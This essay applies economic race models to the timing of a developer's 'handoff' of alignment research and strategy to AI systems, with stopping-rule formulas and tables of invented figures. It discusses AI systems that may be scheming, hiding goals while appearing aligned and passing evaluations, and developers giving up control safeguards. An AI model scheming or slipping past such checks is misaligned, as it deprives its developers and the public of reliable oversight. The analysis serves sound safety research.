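# Race models and the timing of a handoff to AI

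## What a handoff is and why rivals affect its timing

Companies that develop advanced AI already use their own systems to help write code and do research. Some safety researchers expect that a developer's AI systems will one day take over its alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and its strategy for dealing with the dangers of AI. They call this step a handoff. Choosing when to do it is hard because waiting gives the developer more time to test its systems and fix problems, but also gives its rivals more time to work. Race models, which economists first built to study firms competing for a patent, include both effects in one calculation.

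A handoff is the point at which a developer lets AI systems do nearly all the work of aligning their successors, managing outside dangers and setting strategy, without people checking each step. This definition follows *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Greenblatt and Stastny, 2026), a paper from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. The paper uses the term "deferring" to AIs and mentions "hand off" as another name for it. The outside dangers it covers include rival AI projects, hostile states and terrorists with access to AI.

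In full deference, the developer uses and trusts AI systems for everything and has given up what safety researchers call control, meaning it has no safeguards that would reliably stop the systems if they turned out to be seeking power. Deference is partial when either condition is not fully met. People might still make the big strategic choices while AI systems do the research, or the developer might keep weak safeguards that would catch only the cruder kinds of misbehaviour. A developer can also defer task by task, and Redwood Research expects this to matter well before anyone defers in full.

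Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, instead distinguishes two kinds of handoff. A trust-handoff has happened once AI systems could plausibly take over if they tried. A decision-handoff has happened once they make the important decisions in practice, even if a person still formally approves them. Kokotajlo compares the second case to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king has the legal authority, but someone trying to predict the kingdom's next war would do better to study the vizier. Full deference in the Redwood sense is a nearly complete decision-handoff, at least for safety work inside an AI company.

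Both kinds of handoff come in degrees, so they are hard to date. A reader of Kokotajlo's post doubted that anybody will ever make a decision that clearly feels like handing off trust, and that may well be right. Responsibility could shift to AI over many months, in which case a model's "handoff date" means the month when people stop checking the work that matters most.

The argument for waiting is based on handoff risk, R, the probability that a handoff made at a given time ends in catastrophe. The systems might be scheming, hiding their own goals while appearing aligned. They might also mean well but have poor judgement on questions where nobody can check the answer. Assurance work (testing, evaluation and alignment work before the handoff) lowers both risks, but it takes time that faster AI cannot easily shorten, because people have to understand the results. Redwood Research describes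 one test, a trial project a fifth as long as the period the systems will have after the handoff. If that period is five months, the trial takes one month, in which systems working at fifty times human speed would do about four years of work.

A developer's lead is the time its nearest rival would need to reach the developer's present capability. Each month the developer holds its capability still for assurance work shortens that lead by a month, so a developer six months ahead that does this for four months has two months left. It cannot sensibly use up the whole lead, because the AI systems will need some time after the handoff to deal with outside dangers before a less careful project catches up.

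Redwood Research points out that a developer may think its own handoff is unlikely to go well and still judge that the next developer's prospects are worse. That gives it a reason not to let a rival go first. But every developer can believe this about the others, and if they all act on it, they all hurry. The heads of two leading companies have described a similar problem. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind indicated support for a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. They were talking about AI development in general, but a handoff raises the same problem more acutely.

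### Early in time and early in capability

A handoff that comes "too early" can be early in calendar time or early in capability, meaning that the systems receiving the work are still fairly weak.

Minimum handoff capability is the lowest general capability at which AI systems, if aligned, could do the work handed to them. A developer and its competitor might both reach this level in March. The developer stops making its systems more capable, spends nine months on assurance work and hands off in December. The competitor keeps scaling up and hands off in September, to far more capable systems. The first developer hands off three months later by the calendar but earlier in terms of capability.

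Delaying a handoff at a fixed capability gives the developer time to examine the systems that will receive the work, but if capability keeps growing during the delay, the developer must trust a stronger system that may be harder to check. Redwood Research, which favours handing off at a capability only a little above the minimum, welcomes the first kind of delay. It worries that companies will drift into the second, because a handoff sounds more frightening than training the next model. It also notes that a developer with a fixed amount of delay can in principle use it at a low level of capability or at a high one.

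Nearly every race model has only one timing variable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm advances at the same steady speed until it stops for good, so its technology level is the time it has spent in the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) fixes the capability at which development ends, so only the date can move. Cutting the share of computing power that goes into research from 50 to 25 percent delays arrival from 18 months to 22.1 months. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) has no timing variable, since each team gets a single score and the highest score wins.

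When a model's answer is "wait longer", the user still has to decide what is held fixed during the wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops sooner ends up with weaker technology, so the result bears on how capable the systems should be at the handoff. In Gan's, a lab that slows down reaches the same technology later, so the result bears on how many months of work should come before the handoff.

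### A race between two developers

A game-theoretic model describes a situation in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. It lists the players, their options, what they know, and how good each combination of choices is for each of them.

Suppose developers A and B are equally advanced, and each must choose today between handing off now and waiting six months. A handoff now has a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe that would ruin both. After six months of assurance work, the chance is 10 percent. Only the first handoff counts, and if both choose the same date, each is equally likely to be first. Each developer values its own success at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. These numbers are invented. The table gives A's expected result for two values that A might put on a success by B. B's results are the same with the roles reversed.

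| A's choice | B's choice | A's result if B's success is worth 0.4 to A | A's result if B's success is worth 0.8 to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Hand off now | Wait | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wait | Hand off now | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Hand off now | Hand off now | 0.49 | 0.63 |

The top left figure, for example, is the 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by 0.7, the average of A's own success (1) and B's (0.4).

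A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. When B's success is worth 0.4 to A, A does better by handing off now whatever B does. If B waits, A expects 0.70 from handing off now and 0.63 from waiting. If B hands off now, A expects 0.49 from doing the same and 0.28 from waiting. The same holds for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to hand off now. Each then expects 0.49, although each would expect 0.63 if both waited, and neither can do better by waiting alone.

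In the right-hand column, A prefers to wait if B waits (0.81 against 0.70), but prefers to hand off now if B does (0.63 against 0.56). This gives two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both hand off now, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do. With these figures, A should hand off now only if it thinks the chance that B will do so is above roughly 61 percent. An early handoff for that reason is preemption, which means acting earlier than one would like because a rival may act first. Talks between the developers, or a way to monitor each other, could help a good deal here. Talks alone would not be enough in the first case, because each developer would gain by breaking its word.

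Real developers can act in any month, so most models replace the two dates with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, but the probability that the event has happened grows a little more slowly than their sum, because the event can only happen once. In Gan's example, a catastrophe hazard of 1 percent a month sums to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

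The overtaking rate, h, is the chance per month that a rival overtakes the developer, given that none has yet. If h stays at 10 percent a month, the chance that some rival overtakes the developer within six months is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45 percent.

### From patents to AI

Economists worked out this kind of reasoning for patents around 1980. In the early models, such as those of Loury and of Dasgupta and Stiglitz, firms spend money on research and the first to succeed takes the patent. Many of these models are what Doraszelski (2003) calls memoryless, meaning that the knowledge a firm has gained from past research doesn't affect its effort today. Fudenberg and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, remarked that such a contest is hardly a race, since no firm can pull ahead. They contrasted it with models without chance, in which even the smallest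 advantage lets the leading firm shut out its rival while behaving like a monopolist.

A developer with a six-month lead is unlikely to lose it next month, but quite likely to lose it within a year if it stops making progress. The rate at which a rival overtakes it should therefore start low and rise as the rival catches up. A constant rate h is convenient, but it omits most of the lead's effect on when the developer is likely to be overtaken.

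Shulman and Armstrong (2011) announced a simple game-theoretic model of an AI arms race in the abstract of a planned paper. Two years later, they and Bostrom published the first full version, in which teams can gain speed by skimping on safety. The 2013 report cites no patent research, but more recent papers join the two lines of work. The AI models add a shared danger, because a disaster caused by one developer can ruin all of them, including the careful ones, whereas the loser of a patent race has wasted its research budget. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another recent model of competing AI firms, says that this shared danger is how it differs from the early patent models.

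Most of these models describe building or deploying AI, and none of those just named includes a handoff. To apply one, a user has to treat the handoff as the finish line and the risk of handing off as the risk of building the technology. The first substitution is reasonable if AI systems work so fast after a handoff that the first developer to hand off keeps extending its lead. The second needs more care. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops developing faces no further risk of disaster from its own technology and keeps earning money from what it has already built. But a developer waiting to hand off already runs powerful systems every day, and these can do harm before anyone has decided to trust them. Gan accounts for this harm with a separate hazard that builds up each month a model of a given capability is in use, in addition to the hazard of training a stronger one.

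### What a user has to supply

Five inputs determine the date, and a user must find or guess all of them.

- How fast handoff risk falls with assurance work. A single figure for R will not do, because the value of another month lies in how much it lowers R. This is probably the weakest input: Redwood Research leaves out how to estimate the chance that deference goes well, partly for want of a good idea of how to do it.
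- The lead, in months, or the overtaking rate that follows from it. Public releases are a poor guide to it, since companies hold more capable systems internally; *Cooperating against Catastrophe* builds in a delay before rivals can observe them.
- The number of rivals that could realistically get there first. Gan's main calculation has three labs in total.
- What each developer knows. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. In a race that unfolds over time it also matters how soon a developer would notice that a rival had stopped.
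- The cost of coming second. The loss if overtaken, Q, measures how bad it is that a rival gets there first, on a scale where catastrophe is 1. It covers the chance that the rival's handoff goes wrong and whatever the developer loses if it goes right. For a rival that is just as careful and would share the benefits, Q is little more than that rival's own handoff risk. A developer that regards a rival's success as a disaster in itself will put Q close to 1, and will then accept almost any handoff risk of its own to avoid losing.

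## Finding the date when rivals do not react

In the simplest race model, a single developer chooses its handoff date, and its rivals keep working at the same pace whatever it does. The developer therefore faces a fixed overtaking rate, h. The model leaves out preemption, but it is a fair approximation when rivals cannot see how far along the developer is or when it plans to hand off.

### A stopping rule

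The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. It assumes that the first handoff settles the race, and that the developer keeps its capability constant during assurance work, so only that work changes the handoff risk, R(t).

The developer plans to hand off in month t. With a constant overtaking rate, the chance that no rival has got there by then is e^(−ht). In that case the developer hands off and takes the risk R(t). Otherwise it suffers the loss if overtaken, Q. Adding the two possibilities gives the total risk of the plan:

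P(t) = Q(1 − e^(−ht)) + e^(−ht) R(t)

The best date is the one that makes P smallest. The slope of P is e^(−ht) multiplied by h(Q − R(t)) + R′(t), where R′(t) is the slope of handoff risk and is negative while that risk is falling. At the best date the slope of P is zero, which gives:

−R′(t) = h(Q − R(t))

The left side is how much one more month of assurance work lowers handoff risk. The right side is the expected loss from being overtaken in that month. It equals h, the chance of being overtaken that month, multiplied by how much worse it is to be overtaken than to hand off now. The developer should wait while the left side is larger and hand off when the two are equal.

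The right side contains Q − R rather than Q because a developer that loses the race no longer takes the gamble of its own handoff. If R is higher than Q, the right side is negative and the developer would rather lose the race than hand off today, so it should wait as long as assurance work helps at all.

### Worked dates

Suppose R(t) = 0.5e^(−0.1t), with t in months. Handoff risk starts at 50 percent and loses just under a tenth of its remaining value each month. The left side of the rule is then 0.1R, and solving for R gives the risk at which the developer should hand off:

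R = Qh / (h + 0.1)

With h = 0.03 and Q = 0.6, this threshold is 0.018/0.13, or about 14 percent. Handoff risk falls to that level after 12.8 months. The table compares this case with four variations.

| Case | Best handoff month | Handoff risk at that date | Chance a rival gets there first | Total risk, P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.03, Q = 0.6 | 12.8 | 14% | 32% | 29% |
| Less feared rival, Q = 0.3 | 19.8 | 7% | 45% | 17% |
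| Most feared rival, Q = 1 | 7.7 | 23% | 21% | 39% |
| Three rivals, h = 0.09, Q = 0.6 | 5.6 | 28% | 40% | 41% |
| h = 0.03, Q = 0.6, with a floor of 0.1 under R | 12.4 | 22% | 31% | 34% |

With the same decision rule and technology, the developer's opinion of its rival changes the handoff date by about a year. If it expects the rival to do a decent job (Q = 0.3), it works on its own systems for almost 20 months before handing off and accepts a 45 percent chance of losing the race. If it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a catastrophe, it hands off in under eight months, at more than three times the risk of catastrophe.

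With three rivals, the developer hands off even sooner. If each rival independently has a 3 percent chance a month of overtaking, the rates add up to 9 percent a month. The best date is then about 5.6 months away, and the developer hands off at a risk of 28 percent.

In the last row, assurance work cannot remove some of the risk, perhaps because no available test would detect a skilled schemer. Handoff risk still starts at 50 percent but falls towards 10 percent instead of zero, so R(t) = 0.1 + 0.4e^(−0.1t). The date hardly moves. Another month of work now removes less risk, but being overtaken is also a smaller loss when the developer's own handoff is more dangerous, and the two changes nearly cancel. The risk the developer accepts rises from 14 to 22 percent. The rule only finds the least bad date, so a developer can follow it exactly and still hand off at a risk that most people would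 find appalling.

A small error in the handoff date adds little risk. In the first case, handing off in month 10 or month 16 gives a total risk of about 29 percent, less than one percentage point above the minimum, while handing off immediately gives 50 percent. The developer mainly has to avoid an error of half a year or more, but poor estimates of R, Q and h can easily cause one.

### When no rival is close

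If no rival can overtake, h is zero and so is the right side of the rule. The developer should then keep waiting as long as handoff risk is falling at all, and the formula never gives a date. In practice, a developer far ahead of everybody else would not wait forever, because delay has other drawbacks.

One of these is the danger from the systems the developer is already running. Let w be the chance per month that they cause a catastrophe before the handoff. The rule becomes −R′ = h(Q − R) + w(1 − R). With w = 0.01 and no rivals, the developer in the example hands off after 17 months, at a risk of 9 percent. If it also faces the original rival (h = 0.03, Q = 0.6), it hands off after 9.2 months, compared with 12.8 months when w = 0.

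Published models with a single decision-maker have much the same structure and differ mainly in which downside of waiting they include. To apply them here, a user again has to treat the launch as the handoff.

### The value of a month of delay

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a single lab. The multi-lab paper described above covers competition between labs. The lab starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and works towards one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures are judgments from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026. The results depend on those judgments and are not forecasts.

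The lab divides its computing power among serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Here too, running a model and training a stronger one each carry a hazard, and the knowledge gained from safety research lowers both hazards for the current model and all later ones. Pausing capability research therefore gives the lab time to learn more about safety before it trains a stronger model, but also prolongs its exposure to the hazard of running the current one.

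Gan sets these against each other in a formula for the value of one month of pause:

value = mA − w

Here m is the growth in safety knowledge during the month, measured by the share of later hazard it removes. A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of running the present model for that month. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month of pause removes 0.117 from the total hazard. Twelve such months lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan chose m to produce that 40 percent, which is the AI Futures Project's guess for a regime in which outside assessors limit each company's risk. The early benefit is therefore an input, and the model's contribution is to show how the value of a pause changes as the lab advances.

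The net benefit of a pause falls steadily and turns negative at month 15.9. By then, running the current model for another month adds more hazard than the new knowledge removes, and little development remains for that knowledge to make safer. At full speed, the monthly hazard rises from 0.005 to 1.2, and three quarters of the total hazard comes in the last three months. The turning point depends only slightly on how the lab uses its computing power during the pause. A pause is worthwhile until month 16.7 if the lab moves its research computing to safety, and until month 14.8 if it gives all its computing power to customers.

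A possible advantage of pausing later is that stronger models may make safety research more productive. Gan tested this with 12-month pauses that began at different dates. Even when safety research became three times as productive over the 18 months, pausing at the beginning was best. Starting later was noticeably better only if half of what the lab learned early also became useless for the strongest models. The best starting date was then month 9.2, with a final risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

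For a handoff, this is a reason to do much of the assurance work while the systems are still fairly weak. A developer that races to a very capable system and only then stops to test it may be running its most dangerous model for months. The strength of this argument depends on w. If the developer can contain the system well during testing, or run it only occasionally, pausing stays worthwhile until later. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the lab reaches its most capable AI. If danger continues afterwards, knowledge gained late can reduce that danger too, so a late delay can be worthwhile.

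The paper treats the rival as a fixed 12-month limit on delay, about the time the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. This limit makes it possible to check whether any handoff date can meet a safety target. In Gan's scenario, keeping the monthly hazard at or below about 5 percent requires enough safety knowledge to cut the last model's hazard by a factor of 57, or 5.8 halvings. If the lab uses all its computing power for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, 18 of development plus 12 of delay. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule can meet both the hazard limit and the deadline.

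A real schedule also has to leave computing power for building the models. Gan has the lab spend the first year entirely on safety and then follow its original development path. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the lab needs only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service.

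In the handoff example, cutting R from 50 to 5 percent at a rate of 0.1 a month takes 10 × ln 10, or about 23 months. A developer with a one-year lead therefore cannot promise both to hand off at 5 percent risk and to stay ahead.

### Counting lives lost while waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a different harm from delay, the deaths of people from ordinary causes before a superintelligence could save them. The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. These people have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

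If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a launch would lengthen the average life as long as its chance of killing everyone was below 97 percent. That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

When waiting makes the launch safer, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Here m₀ is the present death rate, m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. This is the handoff threshold in another setting, with the death rate of 2.5 percent a year in place of h and a Q of 0.97. Q is slightly less than 1 because people live through the years they spend waiting.

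If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of 9.4 years, and the risk at launch is about 19 percent. If it falls by 50 percent a year, the best delay is 3.9 years and the risk at launch is about 3 percent. If the risk does not fall, an immediate launch is best even at a risk of 95 percent, because waiting gains nothing.

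The longest delays come when safety work is fairly slow but still useful, because fast work soon removes most of the risk and very slow work removes too little to justify waiting. The handoff example follows the same pattern. With h = 0.03 and Q = 0.6, the best date is 7.4 months away if handoff risk falls at a rate of 0.3 a month, and 17 months away if the rate is 0.03. At 0.005, the developer should hand off immediately. So a developer that learns its assurance work is going worse than it thought cannot tell from that alone whether to wait longer or hand off now.

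Ordinary deaths matter much less than rivals when the delay lasts only months. A death rate of 2.5 percent a year is about 0.2 percent a month. If these deaths are the only reason not to wait, the date in the handoff example is about 32 months away, compared with 12.8 months for the single rival. Bostrom considers a leading developer that uses up its lead on extra precautions, which is close to delaying a handoff. He finds this more attractive than a government or international ban because it needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. The drawback is that leads are short. Bostrom put them at a few months and thought it unclear who was ahead.

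In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, although many people alive today care about them. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these odds in exchange for a very long life, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. Bostrom acknowledges that the paper sets future generations aside and that its results do not by themselves support any particular policy. Haggstrom regards these caveats as a convenient way to avoid responsibility for the results.

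The first objection changes the numbers a great deal. If extinction also destroys everything future people might have had, one person's death during the wait is a far smaller loss by comparison, and the best launch date moves later. No value of Q or R can represent the demand for consent, which limits who may choose the date.

Somebody who cares only about whether humanity survives still has a reason not to wait forever, since something else might destroy humanity first. Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of this trade-off, in which it is best to launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. That is the handoff rule with Q = 1. Suppose the background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, and launch risk again starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The best time to launch is then after about 38 years, instead of Bostrom's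 nine, when launch risk has fallen to about 1 percent.

The answer also depends on whose survival is at stake. A government that saw a 1 percent chance of its own destruction each year would launch at a risk of about 9 percent. A company afraid of losing to a competitor is in a similar position but faces a much higher hazard, which was 3 percent a month in the handoff example.

### If the rate of progress changes

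The month-by-month comparison works only if assurance work becomes less useful over time. It can give a badly wrong date if the most useful months are still to come, which could well happen once AI systems start doing much of the safety research.

Suppose handoff risk is 30 percent and falls at a rate of 0.02 a month for the first six months, while people build the tools they need. After that, AI systems can use the tools and the rate rises to 0.2. With h = 0.03 and Q = 0.6, the developer's total risk is 24 percent if it waits just over 12 months, compared with 30 percent if it hands off now. A developer that looked only one month ahead would hand off now, because the first month of work lowers handoff risk by about 0.6 points but adds 0.9 points of expected loss from being overtaken. The developer therefore has to compare P across all the dates it is considering.

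Researchers can make the same mistake. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but might cause extinction. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to let the planner pause for safety work. A correction in August 2025 explained that the code had found dates that were better than those nearby (local optima) but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing was best for some settings.

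Bostrom expects safety work to be fastest just after a system capable enough to launch exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its abilities in their work. In one version of the model, risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five more years and 2 percent after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk at the start is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more. Each of these pauses ends when one of the periods does, so the best time to end the pause is when progress suddenly slows. A developer who doesn't know the exact numbers could watch for the point when researchers doing new assurance work stop finding problems they can fix. But they may also stop because the remaining problems are hard to find.

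### If nobody can measure handoff risk

All of these dates depend on how fast handoff risk falls, which is the weakest of the inputs. Gan points out that no one has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard of catastrophe, and regards this as the most important unknown in the model. In the first worked case, halving the estimated starting risk brings the handoff date forward by 6.9 months.

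Published estimates of AI risk differ by much more than a factor of two. Besides the AI Futures Project's 75 percent, Gan quotes 25 percent from the forecasting group Samotsvety, for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 percent from surveys of AI researchers. These are answers to different questions, but suppose that people inside a company disagreed as widely about handoff risk. Someone who put the risk at 75 percent would wait 16.9 months, someone who put it at 25 percent would wait 5.9 months, and anyone who put it at 10 percent or less would hand off today.

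Tests can narrow the range only if they are informative. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a single large AI project, warns that evaluations are unreliable and that a model can look safe while being both able and inclined to do catastrophic harm. It adds that when tests are inconclusive, fear of being overtaken gives the project an incentive to tolerate some risk of catastrophe. The people estimating R for the stopping rule therefore know which answer would let them go ahead, and may lean towards it.

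Bostrom shows that even crude tests can help decide when to launch. The decision-maker starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, it runs a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. Such a test can reveal a very risky system but barely distinguishes a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The decision-maker launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing, rather than fixing a date in advance.

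Testing can make the launch later or earlier. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, it lengthens the average delay from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, where safety work stays productive for longer, it shortens the average delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. The decision-maker is still better off in that scenario, because it gains more from the shorter wait than it loses from the added risk.

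Bostrom notes that the benefit depends on whether decision-makers will let a bad result delay them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes checkpoints during each model's development where the technical teams must make a positive case to the project's board that it is safe to continue. A developer planning a handoff could similarly write down, before testing starts, how much handoff risk it will accept and which results would make it wait.

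## Letting rivals choose their own dates

Each rival chooses its own handoff date, and will bring it forward if it expects the others to hurry. A model with a fixed overtaking rate leaves this out. To include it, a model has to solve for the overtaking rate and everyone's dates together, because each depends on the other. Armstrong and colleagues did this in the racing-to-the-precipice model, which several later models of AI races extend.

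### From scores to handoff dates

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. All teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time.

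To translate the score into a handoff date, suppose that each team stops scaling when it reaches the minimum handoff capability, does assurance work at that level and then hands off. Let full assurance take 12 months and remove all handoff risk at a steady rate. The safety level is then the share of those 12 months that the team completes, so s = 0.25 means three months of work and a handoff risk of 75 percent. Capability becomes a head start, measured in years. A team hands off in month

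12(µ − c + s)

counted from the earliest month in which any team could reach the minimum. The team with the highest score is the one with the earliest date. The translation assumes that the first handoff settles the race and that a month of assurance work is worth the same to every team.

The number µ measures how much head starts matter compared with assurance work. At µ = 2, the value in most of the examples below, the dates on which teams could reach the minimum are spread over two years. With n teams, the first team's average lead over the second is µ/(n + 1) years, or eight months with two teams and four months with five. These figures are plausible, as *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) considers a leading company with a lead of two to nine months.

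Enmity is harder to judge. It equals the gap between winning and losing safely, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. In the earlier example where B's success was worth 0.4 to A, enmity was 0.6. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a different scale in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* for a race between two states. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. They stress that C can be larger than 1, meaning that a catastrophe can be worse than winning is good. On this scale, enmity is W/(1 + C). If a state gets nothing from losing (W = 1) but considers a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good (C = 9), its enmity is only 0.1. A developer that strongly dislikes losing can therefore still have low enmity if it considers extinction much worse.

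A team with no rivals would do the full 12 months and hand off at no risk, so all the risk in the model comes from racing.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The teams are then in identical positions, so we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same s. In that equilibrium, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning.

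Now let one team cut its safety level by a small amount ε, which brings its handoff forward by 12ε months. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, whatever the number of rivals. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the expected gain is εes/µ. The cost is that the team's handoff becomes riskier by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

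es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

with s capped at 1. At µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams each do the full 12 months of assurance work. Five teams do 4.8 months each and hand off at a risk of 60 percent.

The stopping rule from the previous section gives the same answer. At its planned date, a team has a 1/n chance that nobody has gone before it, and if it delayed further it would lose the lead at a rate of 1/µ a year. Dividing that rate by the 1/n chance gives an average overtaking rate of n/µ a year. The loss if overtaken is Q = 1 − (1 − e)s, so Q − R is es, and the rule becomes 1 = (n/µ)es. But the overtaking rate is now a result instead of an input. It is about 8 percent a month with two teams and 21 percent with five, compared with the 3 percent assumed for a single rival in the earlier worked example.

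In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the case of total ignorance was close to reality, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. A developer about to hand off to AI knows its own position much better, so the next two cases are more relevant.

### When each team knows only its own position

A team that knows its own capability, x, can choose its safety level based on x. Suppose more capable teams always score higher. A team then wins if all its rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/µ)^(n−1).

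If the team cuts its safety by ε, it overtakes rivals that are slightly more capable than itself. Those rivals spend part of their extra head start on safety, so the cut reaches further than ε, to rivals with a capability of up to x + ε/(1 − s′), where s′ is the slope of s(x). The added chance of winning is again worth es, and the added risk again matters only when the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost and cancelling common factors leaves:

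es(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x

A straight line through zero solves this equation:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

again capped at 1. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, a team with a head start of one year does six months of assurance work, and a team with the largest possible head start does all 12. With five teams they do 2.4 and 4.8 months. The danger comes from teams that believe they are weak. Such a team rarely wins, so it loses little by planning a reckless handoff, but when every team happens to be weak, one of those reckless plans is carried out.

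### When everyone can see the lead

In the third case every team knows every capability. Let Δ be the leader's margin over the second team, and call the two A and B. If A plans a safety level of s, B can overtake only by planning slightly less than s − Δ. Its handoff would then succeed with probability s − Δ. If B stays behind, A's handoff succeeds with probability s and B values that at 1 − e, for a total of (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile for B when

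s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e

So A can raise its safety level to s = Δ/e, where B is just unwilling to overtake, or to full safety if Δ is at least e. Less capable teams would have to cut safety even more to overtake A, so they stay behind too.

B's plan stops A from waiting longer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives this plan as part of a more general model. B chooses (1 − e)Δ/e, which gives it exactly A's score. A wins the tie, but B would win the race if A delayed any further.

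Suppose A reaches the minimum handoff capability in month 6 and B in month 9. At an enmity of 1, B is ready to hand off as soon as it reaches that capability, so A has time for only three months of assurance work and hands off in month 9 at a risk of 75 percent. At an enmity of 0.5, the same three-month lead gives A time for six months of work. To overtake A, B would have to hand off after less than three months of its own work, with at most a 25 percent chance of success. Letting A go first is worth as much to B, because A has a 50 percent chance of success and B values A's success half as much as its own.

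The model's results differ widely across Greenblatt's range of leads, which runs from two to nine months. At an enmity of 1, a leader hands off at a risk of 83 percent if it is two months ahead and 25 percent if it is nine months ahead. At an enmity of 0.5, the figures are 67 percent and zero. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which studies when states deploy risky technologies, also finds that the laggard's restraint depends on how hostile the competitors are. If they are only moderately adversarial, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

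The next table shows A's plan in all three cases, for two teams and µ = 2.

| What the teams know | A's assurance work and risk, e = 1 | A's assurance work and risk, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's position | 12 months, 0% | 12 months, 0% |
| Only their own position | 9 months, 25% | 12 months, 0% |
| Everyone's position | 3 months, 75% | 6 months, 50% |

Knowing each other's position is bad for A and B because they are close. If B were a year behind A instead of three months, and both knew it, A could safely take the full 12 months. With only private knowledge and an enmity of 1, A would still stop after nine months, because it couldn't rule out that B was close behind.

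In all three equilibria the most capable team hands off first, just as it would if every team did the same amount of assurance work. Racing only makes that team hand off sooner and with less preparation.

### How much risk the race adds

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster. With no information, it is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if that is negative. With private information, it is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ is smaller than k, and k^n/((n + 1)µ^n) otherwise, where k = en − e + 1. With public information, it is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), plus (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) if µ is larger than e. At µ = 2, the formulas give the following results.

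| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
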